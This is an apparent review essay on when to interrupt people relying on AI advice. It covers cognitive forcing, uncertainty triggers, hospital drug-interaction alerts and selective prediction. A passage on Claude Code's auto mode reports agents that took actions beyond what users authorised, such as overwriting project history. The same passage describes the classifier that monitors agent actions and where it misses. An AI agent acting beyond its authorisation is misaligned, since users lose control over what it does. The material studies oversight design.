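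A later tool, *HiLDe* (2025), shades uncertain tokens in red and lets programmers explore alternatives, with explanations of how each would change the program. It also checks whether an alternative would make a meaningful difference, which should help filter out choices such as variable names. *From Guessing to Placeholding* (2026) describes software that leaves a gap in the code where the model is very uncertain. The programmer then has to decide what goes there, much as in answer-first forcing, although the aim is to save editing time, not to prevent overreliance. The programmer also loses any suggestion that would have been right.

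### Showing uncertainty and acting on it

When an AI displays a confidence score, users have to notice it, understand it and then choose to think harder, and they can fail at any of these steps. A trigger makes the decision for them by interrupting whenever confidence falls below a threshold. However, someone has to choose that threshold in advance, and users who disagree with the choice are still interrupted.

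Showing people the AI's uncertainty sometimes helps. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence significantly improved people's performance. In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic advice with no, moderate or high levels of information about its uncertainty. Both moderate and high levels improved people's understanding of the AI and their cognitive load, which partly explained why they relied on the advice more appropriately. The high level did not make the AI seem more transparent, and Jaki and colleagues recommend a moderate amount. But the confidence display in the meal experiment had no significant benefit.

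People may need help acting on signs of uncertainty, especially in long answers. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *U-Lens* that "seeing uncertainty is not the same as managing it". They first asked 12 people to read long AI-written texts and mark anything that seemed uncertain. Some struggled to tell whether they were uncertain about a passage, or how much of it to mark. Both very specific and vague details made readers suspicious. On unfamiliar subjects, readers often felt unsure about the whole text and could not point to particular claims.

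Mei and colleagues then built a tool that picks out passages to check, ranks them by priority, explains the concern about each one and suggests what to do. They compared it with a simpler display of confidence cues in a test with 18 people, who could do only a limited amount of checking. With the new tool, people checked more efficiently, directed their effort better and reported a lower workload. The tool shows people where to look first but doesn't make them look, so it falls somewhere between a display and a forcing step. The test can't show which of the tool's features led to these improvements.

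*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* includes a version of the task in which people decided for themselves when they needed help, seeing the AI's advice only if they asked for it. They followed advice more often when they had asked for it than when it appeared automatically, whether the advice was right or wrong. On faces where they did not ask, they did better if the AI was wrong and worse if it was right. Overall, they performed no better than when the advice appeared automatically.

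This is probably because people asked when they were unsure, which is also when they were least able to spot bad advice. An uncertainty trigger has a similar weakness if it fires on cases that the user also finds hard, like the blurry pictures mentioned earlier. In those cases, a step that gives people new information to check, such as a source or a second image, might work better than one that only makes them wait.

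### Experiments that combine uncertainty with forcing

Few experiments have examined uncertainty and forcing together. In *Evaluating the Impact of Behavioral Nudges on Students’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen and Do cite a 2025 experiment by Vejandla and colleagues on mental health emergencies as an exception, and describe it as using uncertainty as a trigger for cognitive forcing. It appears to be the experiment on psychiatric cases mentioned earlier, in which forcing did not reduce bias. Their description could mean that low confidence triggered the forcing step, or that the researchers showed uncertainty to everyone in the hope of making them think. Only the first design would test targeting.

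Nguyen and Do's summaries of other work also call for some caution. They write that the AI suggestions in the meal experiment directed people to the right answer, but Buçinca and colleagues made a quarter of those suggestions wrong.

Nguyen and Do tested both approaches on 151 Vietnamese university students. Each student answered one multiple-choice question about a passage on Hollywood, and an AI-written reply always argued for the same wrong answer. One group saw a confident reply straight away. Another saw a hesitant version, with phrases such as "perhaps" and "not fully certain". The other two groups answered first, then saw the confident reply and could change their answer. Before answering, one of these two groups also received AI guidance on how to approach the passage.

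| Group | Students | Correct before seeing the reply | Correct at the end | Chose the AI's wrong answer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident reply | 49 | – | 45% | 35% |
| Hesitant reply | 30 | – | 30% | 40% |
| Answer first | 42 | 36% | 21% | 64% |
| Answer first, with guidance | 30 | 47% | 20% | 53% |

Neither approach reduced overreliance. The hesitant reply made no significant difference, although Nguyen and Do cite an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Nguyen and Do suggest that their students took the hesitation as a sign of intellectual humility, which made the AI seem more trustworthy, but they did not measure how students interpreted the wording.

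The students who had to answer first did worse than those who saw the confident reply at once, but this comparison is weak. The two answer-first groups together were right 40% of the time before they saw any reply. The students who saw the confident reply at once were right 45% of the time, even though it argued for a wrong answer. Bad advice is unlikely to have helped them, so they may have been better at this question to begin with.

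The change within each answer-first group is more informative. Among the 42 students who had no guidance, the number with the correct answer fell from 15 to 9 after they saw the AI's reply, while the number choosing the AI's wrong answer rose from 17 to 27. Their confidence did not change significantly. On this question, answering first did not protect them from a persuasive wrong explanation.

The experiment provides little evidence about uncertainty triggers, because everyone in the forcing groups got the forcing step and the AI's hesitant wording was scripted rather than based on its actual confidence. A proper test would need many questions, AI answers that were sometimes right, and confidence scores that varied between answers. It could then compare forcing on the low-confidence answers with forcing on the same number of randomly chosen answers, to see whether timing interruptions by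 the AI's uncertainty works better than chance.

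## How can the stakes of a decision set the trigger?

Designers usually build a stakes trigger by sorting cases in advance into a few tiers by how much harm a mistake would do, then giving the more serious tiers a stronger forcing step. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), for example, classifies actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong.

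Stakes have to be weighed together with the chance of error. Suppose one AI suggests drug doses and another writes photo captions. Count a bad caption as a loss of 1 and a lethal dose as a loss of 10,000. Rejecting a correct output costs 1 in both cases, because someone has to recheck the dose or rewrite the caption, and each interruption costs 0.1 in time and annoyance. If forcing helps and harms people as often as it did in the meal experiment, the earlier decision rule gives these results:

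| | Drug dose | Photo caption |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is wrong | 0.1% | 30% |
| Loss from accepting the error | 10,000 | 1 |
| Expected gain from the forcing step | 1.9 | 0.06 |
| Expected cost of the forcing step | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The forcing step is worth using on the dose but not on the caption, although the caption is 300 times as likely to be wrong. An uncertainty trigger set at 80% confidence would interrupt on the caption and not on the dose. A trigger based only on stakes would interrupt on every dose, however reliable the AI was. If the AI got only one dose in a million wrong, the expected gain would be about 0.002, which is too small to justify the interruption.

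The break-even point in this example is about one wrong dose in 13,000. Developers would have to see roughly 39,000 doses in a row without an error to be 95% sure that the AI's error rate was lower than that. Few will have that much evidence, which is a good reason to interrupt on every case in the most serious tier.

### Drug-interaction alerts in hospitals

The longest-running evidence on stakes triggers comes from prescribing software, which warns doctors when two drugs could be dangerous together. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed pooled earlier studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (2025) and found that doctors overrode 79.8% of these warnings. A common explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them.

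*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. Only one tiered its alerts, presenting them differently according to severity. The researchers analysed a year of records from 2004 and 2005, with 31,876 alerts at the tiered hospital and 39,474 at the untiered one.

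| Alerts that doctors complied with | Tiered hospital | Untiered hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 29% | 10% |
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

According to the slide *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, the most severe alerts at the tiered hospital were hard stops, which doctors could not override. The 100% figure therefore does not show that doctors paid more attention. A forcing step differs from a hard stop because it makes doctors think about the decision instead of taking it away from them.

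The moderate alerts are better evidence, because doctors at both hospitals could override them and usually did. The slide suggests that doctors at the tiered hospital had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, and complying with an alert is not always right.

### A hospital that lost its tiers

A later change at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston helps to separate the number of alerts from their design. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, studied what happened in its outpatient clinics when the hospital replaced its own software with a commercial system. The old software had three tiers:

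| Severity | What the doctor saw | Example of a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | A red box, with no way to continue without dropping one of the drugs | A dangerous rise in blood pressure |
| Medium | A yellow box that required a reason for continuing | Digoxin poisoning |
| Lower | A note at the top of the screen that needed no response | Higher levels of one of the drugs |

The medium tier is the closest to cognitive forcing, since the doctor had to give a reason before going ahead. In the new system, every alert interrupted the doctor, and the tiers differed only in their colours, icons and labels. The alerts appeared together when the doctor signed the orders, and the doctor could dismiss them all with one click, without giving a reason.

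Interruptions rose from about 2 to about 11 per 100 orders. Doctors accepted 7.5% of medium-severity alerts, down from 29.3%, and 8.4% of the most severe ones, which they had previously been unable to override. The new system's longer list of interactions included more unimportant ones, but that can't fully explain the drop, because acceptance also fell for the same pairs of drugs. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with the blood thinner warfarin, it fell from 31.7% to 17.9%.

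The hospital then hid the lowest tier unless doctors asked to see it, which halved the number of interaction alerts. Acceptance of the most severe alerts rose only from 9.1% to 12.7%. Wright and colleagues concluded that the timing and design of the alerts probably mattered more than their number. They also suggested that doctors who had lost trust in the alerts might not regain it when the number fell.

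For AI advice, this suggests a good trigger cannot make up for a forcing step that people can easily click through. It also suggests that starting with uniform forcing and targeting it later could be a mistake, because people may have learned to ignore it by then.

### Interrupting only for serious cases

Other hospitals have removed alerts, with mixed results. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes how Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center stopped showing alerts of intermediate severity. Among orders with only one alert, acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 2.1% to 3.9%. But the number of accepted interaction alerts fell from 398 to 175 over five months because there were far fewer alerts.

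The higher rate does not necessarily mean that people were paying more attention to severe alerts. They may always have accepted severe alerts more often, while intermediate alerts lowered the average. The researchers could not separate the two kinds in the earlier data, and acknowledged that the rate for severe alerts alone might not have changed.

Some interruptions achieve so little that they can be removed with almost no loss. The University of Iowa had an alert about medications that had been on hold for more than 48 hours. According to *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025), making it non-interruptive cut clicks on it from 33,632 to 305 over six months. The median time on hold did not change significantly (81.5 hours before and 85.6 after).

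A randomised trial in Dutch intensive care units provides stronger support for selective alerts. The units used alerts that covered only high-risk drug combinations. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, report that the alerts reduced the use of these combinations and shortened stays in intensive care. But some of the units had no interaction alerts beforehand, so the trial partly measured the benefit of adding alerts.

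The wider evidence is favourable but weak. Bell and colleagues reviewed 69 studies of prescribing alerts, and 58 found better prescribing, including all four studies of purely passive alerts, which need no response. However, few studies measured patient outcomes, and most did not meet the reviewers' quality criteria.

Very strict alerts can also cause harm. Penn Medicine describes a trial of a "nearly hard stop" meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin together with a particular antibiotic. Doctors responded as intended to 57.2% of these alerts, compared with 13.5% in the control group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, although none came to harm. In the earlier rule, this is the harm of abandoning a correct decision, and it can be great in the same cases where errors are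 most dangerous.

### What carries over to AI advice

An interaction alert challenges a decision the doctor has already made, while a forcing step prompts someone to check a decision the AI has suggested. Someone who clicks through without thinking will therefore override the alert but accept the AI's advice. This makes the hospital acceptance rates weak evidence of how often people would catch an AI's mistakes. The evidence about attention is more likely to apply to forcing steps, because habitual clicking defeats both safeguards.

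Unlike a 30-second delay, interaction alerts also show the doctor which drugs are involved and why they may be dangerous. Forcing steps for serious cases could likewise point to something specific, such as the dose or the patient's other medication.

Hospitals can list dangerous drug pairs in advance, but the stakes of a chatbot's answer depend on how the person will use it. A question about a drug's effects might come from a student writing an essay or from someone about to take the drug. The software may be unable to distinguish these cases, so stakes tiers are easier to apply in products with a narrow purpose.

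### Approval prompts in AI agents

Stakes tiers are also easier to apply to AI agents, because the software can inspect an action before the agent carries it out. Many agents ask for the user's approval before taking a risky action. This is a fairly weak forcing step, since users can click "approve" without reading the request.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into three tiers by risk. The agent carries out low-risk, reversible actions, such as web searches, without asking. For medium-risk actions, it notifies the user and allows a short time, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. It waits for explicit approval before high-risk, irreversible or costly actions.

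The guide also suggests that an agent could stop asking about actions a user always approves. This seems reasonable for web searches, but approval is as poor a signal here as acceptance is with code suggestions, because users may approve everything once they stop reading the prompts.

Some developers require approval for the most important kinds of action, whatever the user's settings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes software for scientific computing whose agents can read logs and query documentation freely. By default, they can also work within the user's project. But submitting a scientific workflow always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

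*Magentic-UI* (2025) leaves more to the judgement of a language model. It instructs the model to require approval for actions that are irreversible or could be harmful, and to ask when unsure. For instance, typing sensitive information into a website needs approval, but an ordinary search does not.

The most detailed published figures come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its permission requests. Most requests were probably safe, so the rate does not by itself show that users were careless. But 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

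Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. Only 13.6% rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline in longer sessions.

Human review would have added little to the classifier, because testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. If either could block a command, together they would have caught just under 90% of the dangerous commands. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and might have looked more carefully if they had seen only a few prompts.

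#### How the classifier decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that sorts actions by risk. Reading files needs no check. Neither does editing files inside the project, because users can review those changes with version control, which records earlier versions. Most other actions go to the classifier, which checks for dangers such as permanent deletion, data leaks and changes to shared systems. It also checks whether the user authorised the action.

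A quick filter checks each of these actions first and leans towards blocking. A slower step, in which the model reasons about the action, then reviews whatever the filter has flagged. Anthropic measured their errors on ordinary actions, on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and on simulated data leaks:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
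|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The full system therefore had a hit rate of 83% on the real cases and a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. With only 52 cases, the true hit rate could plausibly be from about 70% to 90%.

The difference between these error rates would matter a lot to a person reviewing every flagged action. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous. The quick filter would flag about 9 of them and about 850 harmless ones. The full system would flag about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. It would miss one more dangerous action than the filter, but a person reviewing 48 flagged actions might well catch more of the dangerous ones than a person reviewing nearly 860.

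However, auto mode usually blocks flagged actions instead of asking the user to review them. It tells the agent why, and the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. Anthropic's results therefore show that a classifier can outperform people who see many prompts, but they do not show how well people would review a few selected ones.

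Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This is encouraging because it suggests that people engage with some prompts. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of how well they notice danger.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to clean up a proposed code change without agreeing to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

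### Problems with setting the tiers

A stakes trigger depends on someone's judgement of what is serious. Wright and colleagues note that experts agree about the most and least severe drug interactions but not about many in between. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus even on how many severity levels there should be. Interviews in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* showed that the people who manage alerts and those who receive them have different priorities.

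Managers may worry about legal liability if they turn off an alert and a patient is harmed, but doctors are the ones the alerts interrupt. One solution is to reserve the strictest steps for cases where experts agree, and let users help decide the rest. Brigham and Women's Hospital developed its original tiers over two decades with a team of pharmacists and doctors, but smaller institutions may not have the staff for this.

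Even a sensible general ranking can be wrong for a particular patient. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. Pharmacists reviewed some of these overrides and made a recommendation in only 3.2% of those reviewed, so most of those were probably reasonable. Some false alarms occurred because the software ignored details such as measurements of the patient's heart rhythm.

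The remedy is to give the trigger more information about the case. For example, Anthropic's classifier checks whether the agent is about to send code to a public or private destination, because the same command could be routine in one setting and a serious leak in another. This makes the trigger more accurate but requires more data and maintenance.

Many small errors can add up to more harm than a few large ones. If the AI in the earlier example wrote 50,000 captions a year and got 30% wrong, the total loss would be 15,000, more than the loss from one lethal dose. Forcing people to check every caption would still take more effort than it was worth, because the effort grows with the number of captions just as the benefit does. Improving the AI or checking a sample of its captions would probably be a better use of time. The case for checking every output is stronger if errors build on one another,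 because each then does more harm than it would alone.

*Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes a Japanese hospital that removed two types of low-priority alert that had appeared about 13,000 times a month. One warned that the hospital would receive less money for prescriptions with seven or more drugs. After the removal, the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. The researchers saw no resulting harm to patients, but small changes like this are easy to miss unless someone tracks the total.

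### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says that oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". People overseeing a system must be able to override its output and stop the system. Its design must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. According to *Article 14*, these rules apply from December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, and from August 2028 to those under Annex I.

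The article does not mention forcing steps, and in general it neither requires nor forbids selective prompts. Its emphasis on proportionate oversight seems compatible with them, provided people can still intervene when no prompt appears. Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias. A provider might argue that occasional prompts help people stay aware of it, but awareness alone may not change how people respond to bad advice.

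For remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance from features such as their faces, the Act comes close to requiring cognitive forcing every time. At least two qualified people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it, however confident the AI is. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

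## Why interrupt the user instead of hiding the doubtful answer?

If a system can detect that its answer is probably wrong, interrupting the user seems roundabout when it could withhold the answer, hand the case to a person, or correct the mistake. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports this objection. On meals where the AI was wrong, people did better with forcing than with explanations, but best with no AI at all. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* showed that advice makes people much less willing to admit that they don't know, which is another reason to hide a doubtful answer.

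Correcting the mistake would be better still, but an AI that already gives its most likely answer has no better one to offer, even if its confidence is only 40%. It would need new information, perhaps from a search or a slower model, and some doubt would usually remain. The designer then has to choose between showing the answer, hiding it and adding a forcing step.

### Selective prediction and learning to defer

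In selective prediction, a system answers only the cases it is likely to get right. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, trace the idea to work by Chow in 1970. Designers have to balance the accuracy of the answers against the share of cases left unanswered. In learning to defer, the system hands a case to a person only when the person is more likely to be right than the system. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) describes an early version by Madras and colleagues that compared the model's confidence with the human's. Later versions account for how many cases each expert can handle and for some errors being worse than others.

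Deferral can save a lot of work. Bondi and colleagues designed a system to sort wildlife camera photos, most of which contain no animals. They estimated that people would review about 1,000 photos a month instead of 109,000, which would take at most 3 hours instead of 302. But nobody would check the other 99%, so this differs from the AI-assisted decisions discussed so far, where a person always has the final word.

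Choosing between the person's answer and the machine's can also waste information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives the example of a task with two clues, where the machine gets one and the person gets the other. Neither clue alone always identifies the right category, so sometimes both answers are wrong, and even a system that always picked the better one would fail. Forcing avoids this problem in principle, because the person still sees the AI's answer and can combine it with what they know.

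Another weakness is that deferral methods usually treat people as equally reliable all day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) criticises them for ignoring tiredness and learning.

### How people react to a missing answer

Researchers often use simulations to test systems that hide doubtful answers, combining decisions that people and an AI made separately. This assumes that people who know the AI has withheld an answer will decide as they would without an AI, but two experiments suggest that they don't.

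Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people whether wildlife photos contained an animal. Each person saw 80 photos on which the AI had deferred, chosen so that its predictions were right for exactly half. Some photos came with the AI's prediction, some with a notice that it had deferred, some with both and some with neither. People were right 58.4% of the time with neither and 61.9% with the notice alone, which was the best result. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people expect a difficult photo and concentrate harder, which would make it a little like a forcing step.

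The predictions did more harm than good. Compared with no message, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. By these figures, hiding a prediction improves accuracy whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds about 37%. Hiding the predictions stopped the AI from misleading people, but on the photos that the AI got wrong, they were still right only about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

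Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a less favourable reaction among 259 clinicians. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. They handled three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw all the AI's predictions. For the other group, the software withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The results cover only the predictions that the software would withhold:

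| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to normal but did not help with missed ones. The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it was not. Tiredness could also have contributed, because the cases without AI always came first.

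Withholding advice can also affect how people treat later advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people each made eight financial decisions, and for some of them the AI withheld its advice on two decisions chosen at random. Among the people who rated their own financial skill highest, withholding advice raised acceptance of later advice from 38% to 53% and made the task feel less demanding. Among everyone else, acceptance fell from 73% to 68%, but the change was not significant. The advice was always sound, so the experiment does not show whether the self-rated experts would also have accepted more bad advice.

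### Showing advice only when it should help

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a more selective way of withholding advice. Their 1,096 Mechanical Turk participants each read descriptions of 50 criminal defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to break the terms of release before trial, by committing another crime or failing to appear in court. An algorithm also estimated this risk, and a separate model determined whether participants saw its estimate.

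Noti and Chen had trained that model on 6,250 estimates from an earlier experiment. It learned to use the details of the case and both estimates to predict when the algorithm would be more accurate than the person. In the new experiment, it made the right choice 74% of the time and showed the algorithm's estimate in 37% of cases.

The score below is 1 minus the squared error. For example, someone who estimated a 30% risk for a defendant who kept to the terms would score 1 − 0.3², or 0.91.

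| When people saw the algorithm's estimate | Participants | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 258 | 0.719 |
| On random cases | 200 | 0.755 |
| Always | 220 | 0.770 |
| When the model predicted that it would help | 218 | 0.781 |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 200 | 0.825 |

Selective advice was significantly better than constant advice, and the last row shows how much a perfect selector could add. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80. Selective advice did not reduce every kind of error, though. When estimates above 30% count as high risk, people with selective advice wrongly classed 23% of the reliable defendants as high risk, compared with 38% for constant advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke the terms, compared with 42% for constant advice.

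This experiment does not set hiding against forcing, because everyone had to give an estimate before they could see the algorithm's. The group that always saw it was therefore under uniform answer-first forcing, and the selective group had the same forcing step with some of the advice removed. The results show that hiding advice can improve on uniform forcing. They also show how the two can depend on each other, since the model needed the person's first estimate to decide whether to reveal the algorithm's. (The selective group may also have gained because people followed advice more readily when it was scarce.)

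Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, give the general rule behind this approach. A system should reveal information only when this is expected to reduce the person's errors, starting with the cases where it would help most. To estimate the benefit, developers need some people to decide each case with the information and others to decide it without. If the estimates are poor, the system can do worse than one that never reveals anything. In two user studies, a learned rule did at least as well as letting people choose when to see the information.

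### Making people answer first when they are likelier to be right

An uncertainty trigger depends only on the AI's chance of being right. If the AI is 60% likely to be right and the user only 50%, telling the user to rely on their own judgement makes a correct answer less likely. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, therefore estimated both chances and compared several ways of using them. Their study is the closest available comparison of hiding doubtful answers with targeted forcing.

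The task was to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from their age, education, occupation, marital status and working hours. The AI's calibrated confidence served as its chance of being right. Estimating the person's chance took more work:

1. The person made 20 predictions without help.
2. Software turned these into simple rules, such as predicting a high income for married people with many years of education.
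3. The person corrected any rules that did not match how they made decisions.
4. For each new case, the software found the ten most similar past cases with known answers and checked how often the person's rules would have been right.

Past cases that closely resemble the new one count for more. Each has a weight *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*), where *d* is its distance from the new case. The person's estimated chance of being right is the average, over the ten cases, of

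*w* × (1 if the rules are right, 0 if they are wrong) + (1 − *w*) × 0.5

Suppose the rules are right on eight of the ten cases. If all ten are identical to the new case, every weight is 1 and the estimate is 80%. If all ten are at a distance of 2 from it, every weight is 0.5 and the estimate drops to 65%, which is closer to chance.

In a check with 30 people, the estimates correlated moderately with actual accuracy (0.48). Ma and colleagues then looked at cases where only the person or only the AI was right. Comparing their estimated chances of being right identified the correct one 76% of the time, against 67% for a cut-off on the AI's confidence. People's own confidence didn't help, since it was unrelated to their accuracy in a small preliminary study.

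The main experiment had 289 valid participants, with 56 to 59 in each of five groups. After the first 20 predictions, each person made 20 more under one of these conditions:

| What people saw | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| The recommendation and both estimated chances | 75.8% |
| Answer first when the person was likelier to be right; otherwise the recommendation at once | 76.7% |
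| No recommendation when the person was likelier to be right; otherwise the recommendation | 75.4% |

The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so the last three designs all achieved complementarity. Only the answer-first design was significantly better than showing the AI's confidence. Its lead of 1.3 points over hiding the doubtful answer, about a quarter of a question out of 20, could easily be chance.

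The difference is clearer in cases where the person was more likely than the AI to be right, but the AI's recommendation was also correct. In these cases, people did significantly better if they answered first and then saw the recommendation than if they never saw it. Hiding recommendations also seemed to make some people sceptical of the AI, which could lead them to ignore good recommendations later. However, people found the answer-first design more complex than the confidence display.

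This experiment only partly hid the AI's answer, because people could still see an explanation of its reasoning, which may have hinted at the answer. No group answered first on every case, so the results do not show whether targeted forcing works better than uniform forcing.

### Hiding and forcing in the meal task

The meal experiment allows a rough comparison of the two approaches with triggers of different quality. As before, a forcing step adds 0.19 correct decisions for each hit and removes 0.05 for each false alarm. If people who see no advice perform like the group with no AI, hiding a wrong answer adds 0.41 correct decisions (accuracy rises from 8% to 49%), and hiding a correct one removes about 0.32 (accuracy falls from 72% to 40%).

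| Trigger | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Score with forcing | Score with hiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Imperfect | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Like the calibrated trigger set at 70% confidence | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Fires on every case | 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.42 |

The objection therefore holds for a system that flags all of its wrong answers and no correct ones. With the imperfect trigger, forcing is slightly better, because half the answers it flags are correct, and hiding a correct answer does over six times as much harm as interrupting the user. Hiding is better only if the hit rate is more than about 3.7 times the false-alarm rate. If the AI were wrong on 10% of meals instead of 25%, the hit rate would have to be about 11 times the false-alarm rate.

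The same figures also give a rule for a single case. If neither forcing nor hiding took any time or effort, the best choice would be to show the answer normally when its chance of being wrong was below 21%, add a forcing step between 21% and 55%, and hide the answer above 55%.

This calculation is only an illustration. With the imperfect trigger, forcing is ahead by less than one percentage point, while the averages used in the calculation have standard errors of two to four points. If forcing made people reject 10% of correct answers instead of 5%, the two approaches would tie.

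The figures for hiding are also uncertain, because they assume that people react to a hidden answer as if there were no AI. Among the clinicians, wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points, and withholding them recovered only 5. If hiding recovered the same proportion in the meal task, it would add about 0.17 per wrong answer, slightly less than forcing, so forcing would be better even with a perfect trigger. But the notice in the wildlife experiment made people more accurate, which would favour hiding.

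### When forcing is the better response

Forcing makes the most sense when the AI's answer is doubtful but still quite likely to be right, and the user would do much worse without it. The forcing step also has to help people catch errors. Answering first did not protect the Vietnamese students described earlier from a persuasive wrong explanation, so hiding the explanation would probably have been safer.

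Hiding the answer is better when most of the flagged answers are wrong and the user can manage alone. If the user is also likely to be wrong, neither approach will help much, and the case should go to someone with more expertise or wait for more information. Hiding the answer also leaves the user with more work. In the meal experiment, people with no AI found the task harder than people who had AI with cognitive forcing (3.66 versus 2.84 on a five-point scale).

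The choice also depends on how much of the output is in doubt. If an AI summarises a long document and only one date is uncertain, hiding the whole summary would also hide a lot of useful information. The software could instead leave out the date or make the user check it against the document. Leaving it out is safe only if the user notices that the date is missing and knows why.

Finally, hiding an answer can make one kind of mistake more likely. Jabbour and colleagues note that failing to give a needed treatment for acute respiratory failure may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one. If clinicians tend to read a missing prediction as a sign that nothing is wrong, a forcing step that makes them explicitly consider the disease could be safer, even if overall accuracy were the same.

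## Can a system find out who relies on it too much?

Wrong advice from an AI can mislead one person and not another, because some people check it. The earlier decision rule accounts for this through *g*, the chance, when the AI is wrong, that a forcing step turns an accepted error into a correct decision. Suppose one user accepts 90% of the AI's errors and another accepts 10%. If the step corrects 30% of the errors each would have accepted, about the rate in the meal experiment, *g* is 0.27 for the first user and 0.03 for the second. If the step also makes both users abandon correct advice 5% of the time, and takes no time or effort, it is worth using when the AI is more than about 16% likely to be wrong for the first user and about 63% for the second.

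If a system could distinguish between these two people, it would rarely need to interrupt the careful one. But it normally can't identify which of its answers are wrong, so when someone accepts an answer, it can't determine whether that person is overrelying on it or rightly agreeing.

### Puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) studied these differences with logic puzzles about sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines. The best medicine scored 1, one that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, for an average score of 0.70. The researchers counted agreement with a wrong or second-best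 recommendation as overreliance, a slightly broader definition than the one used so far.

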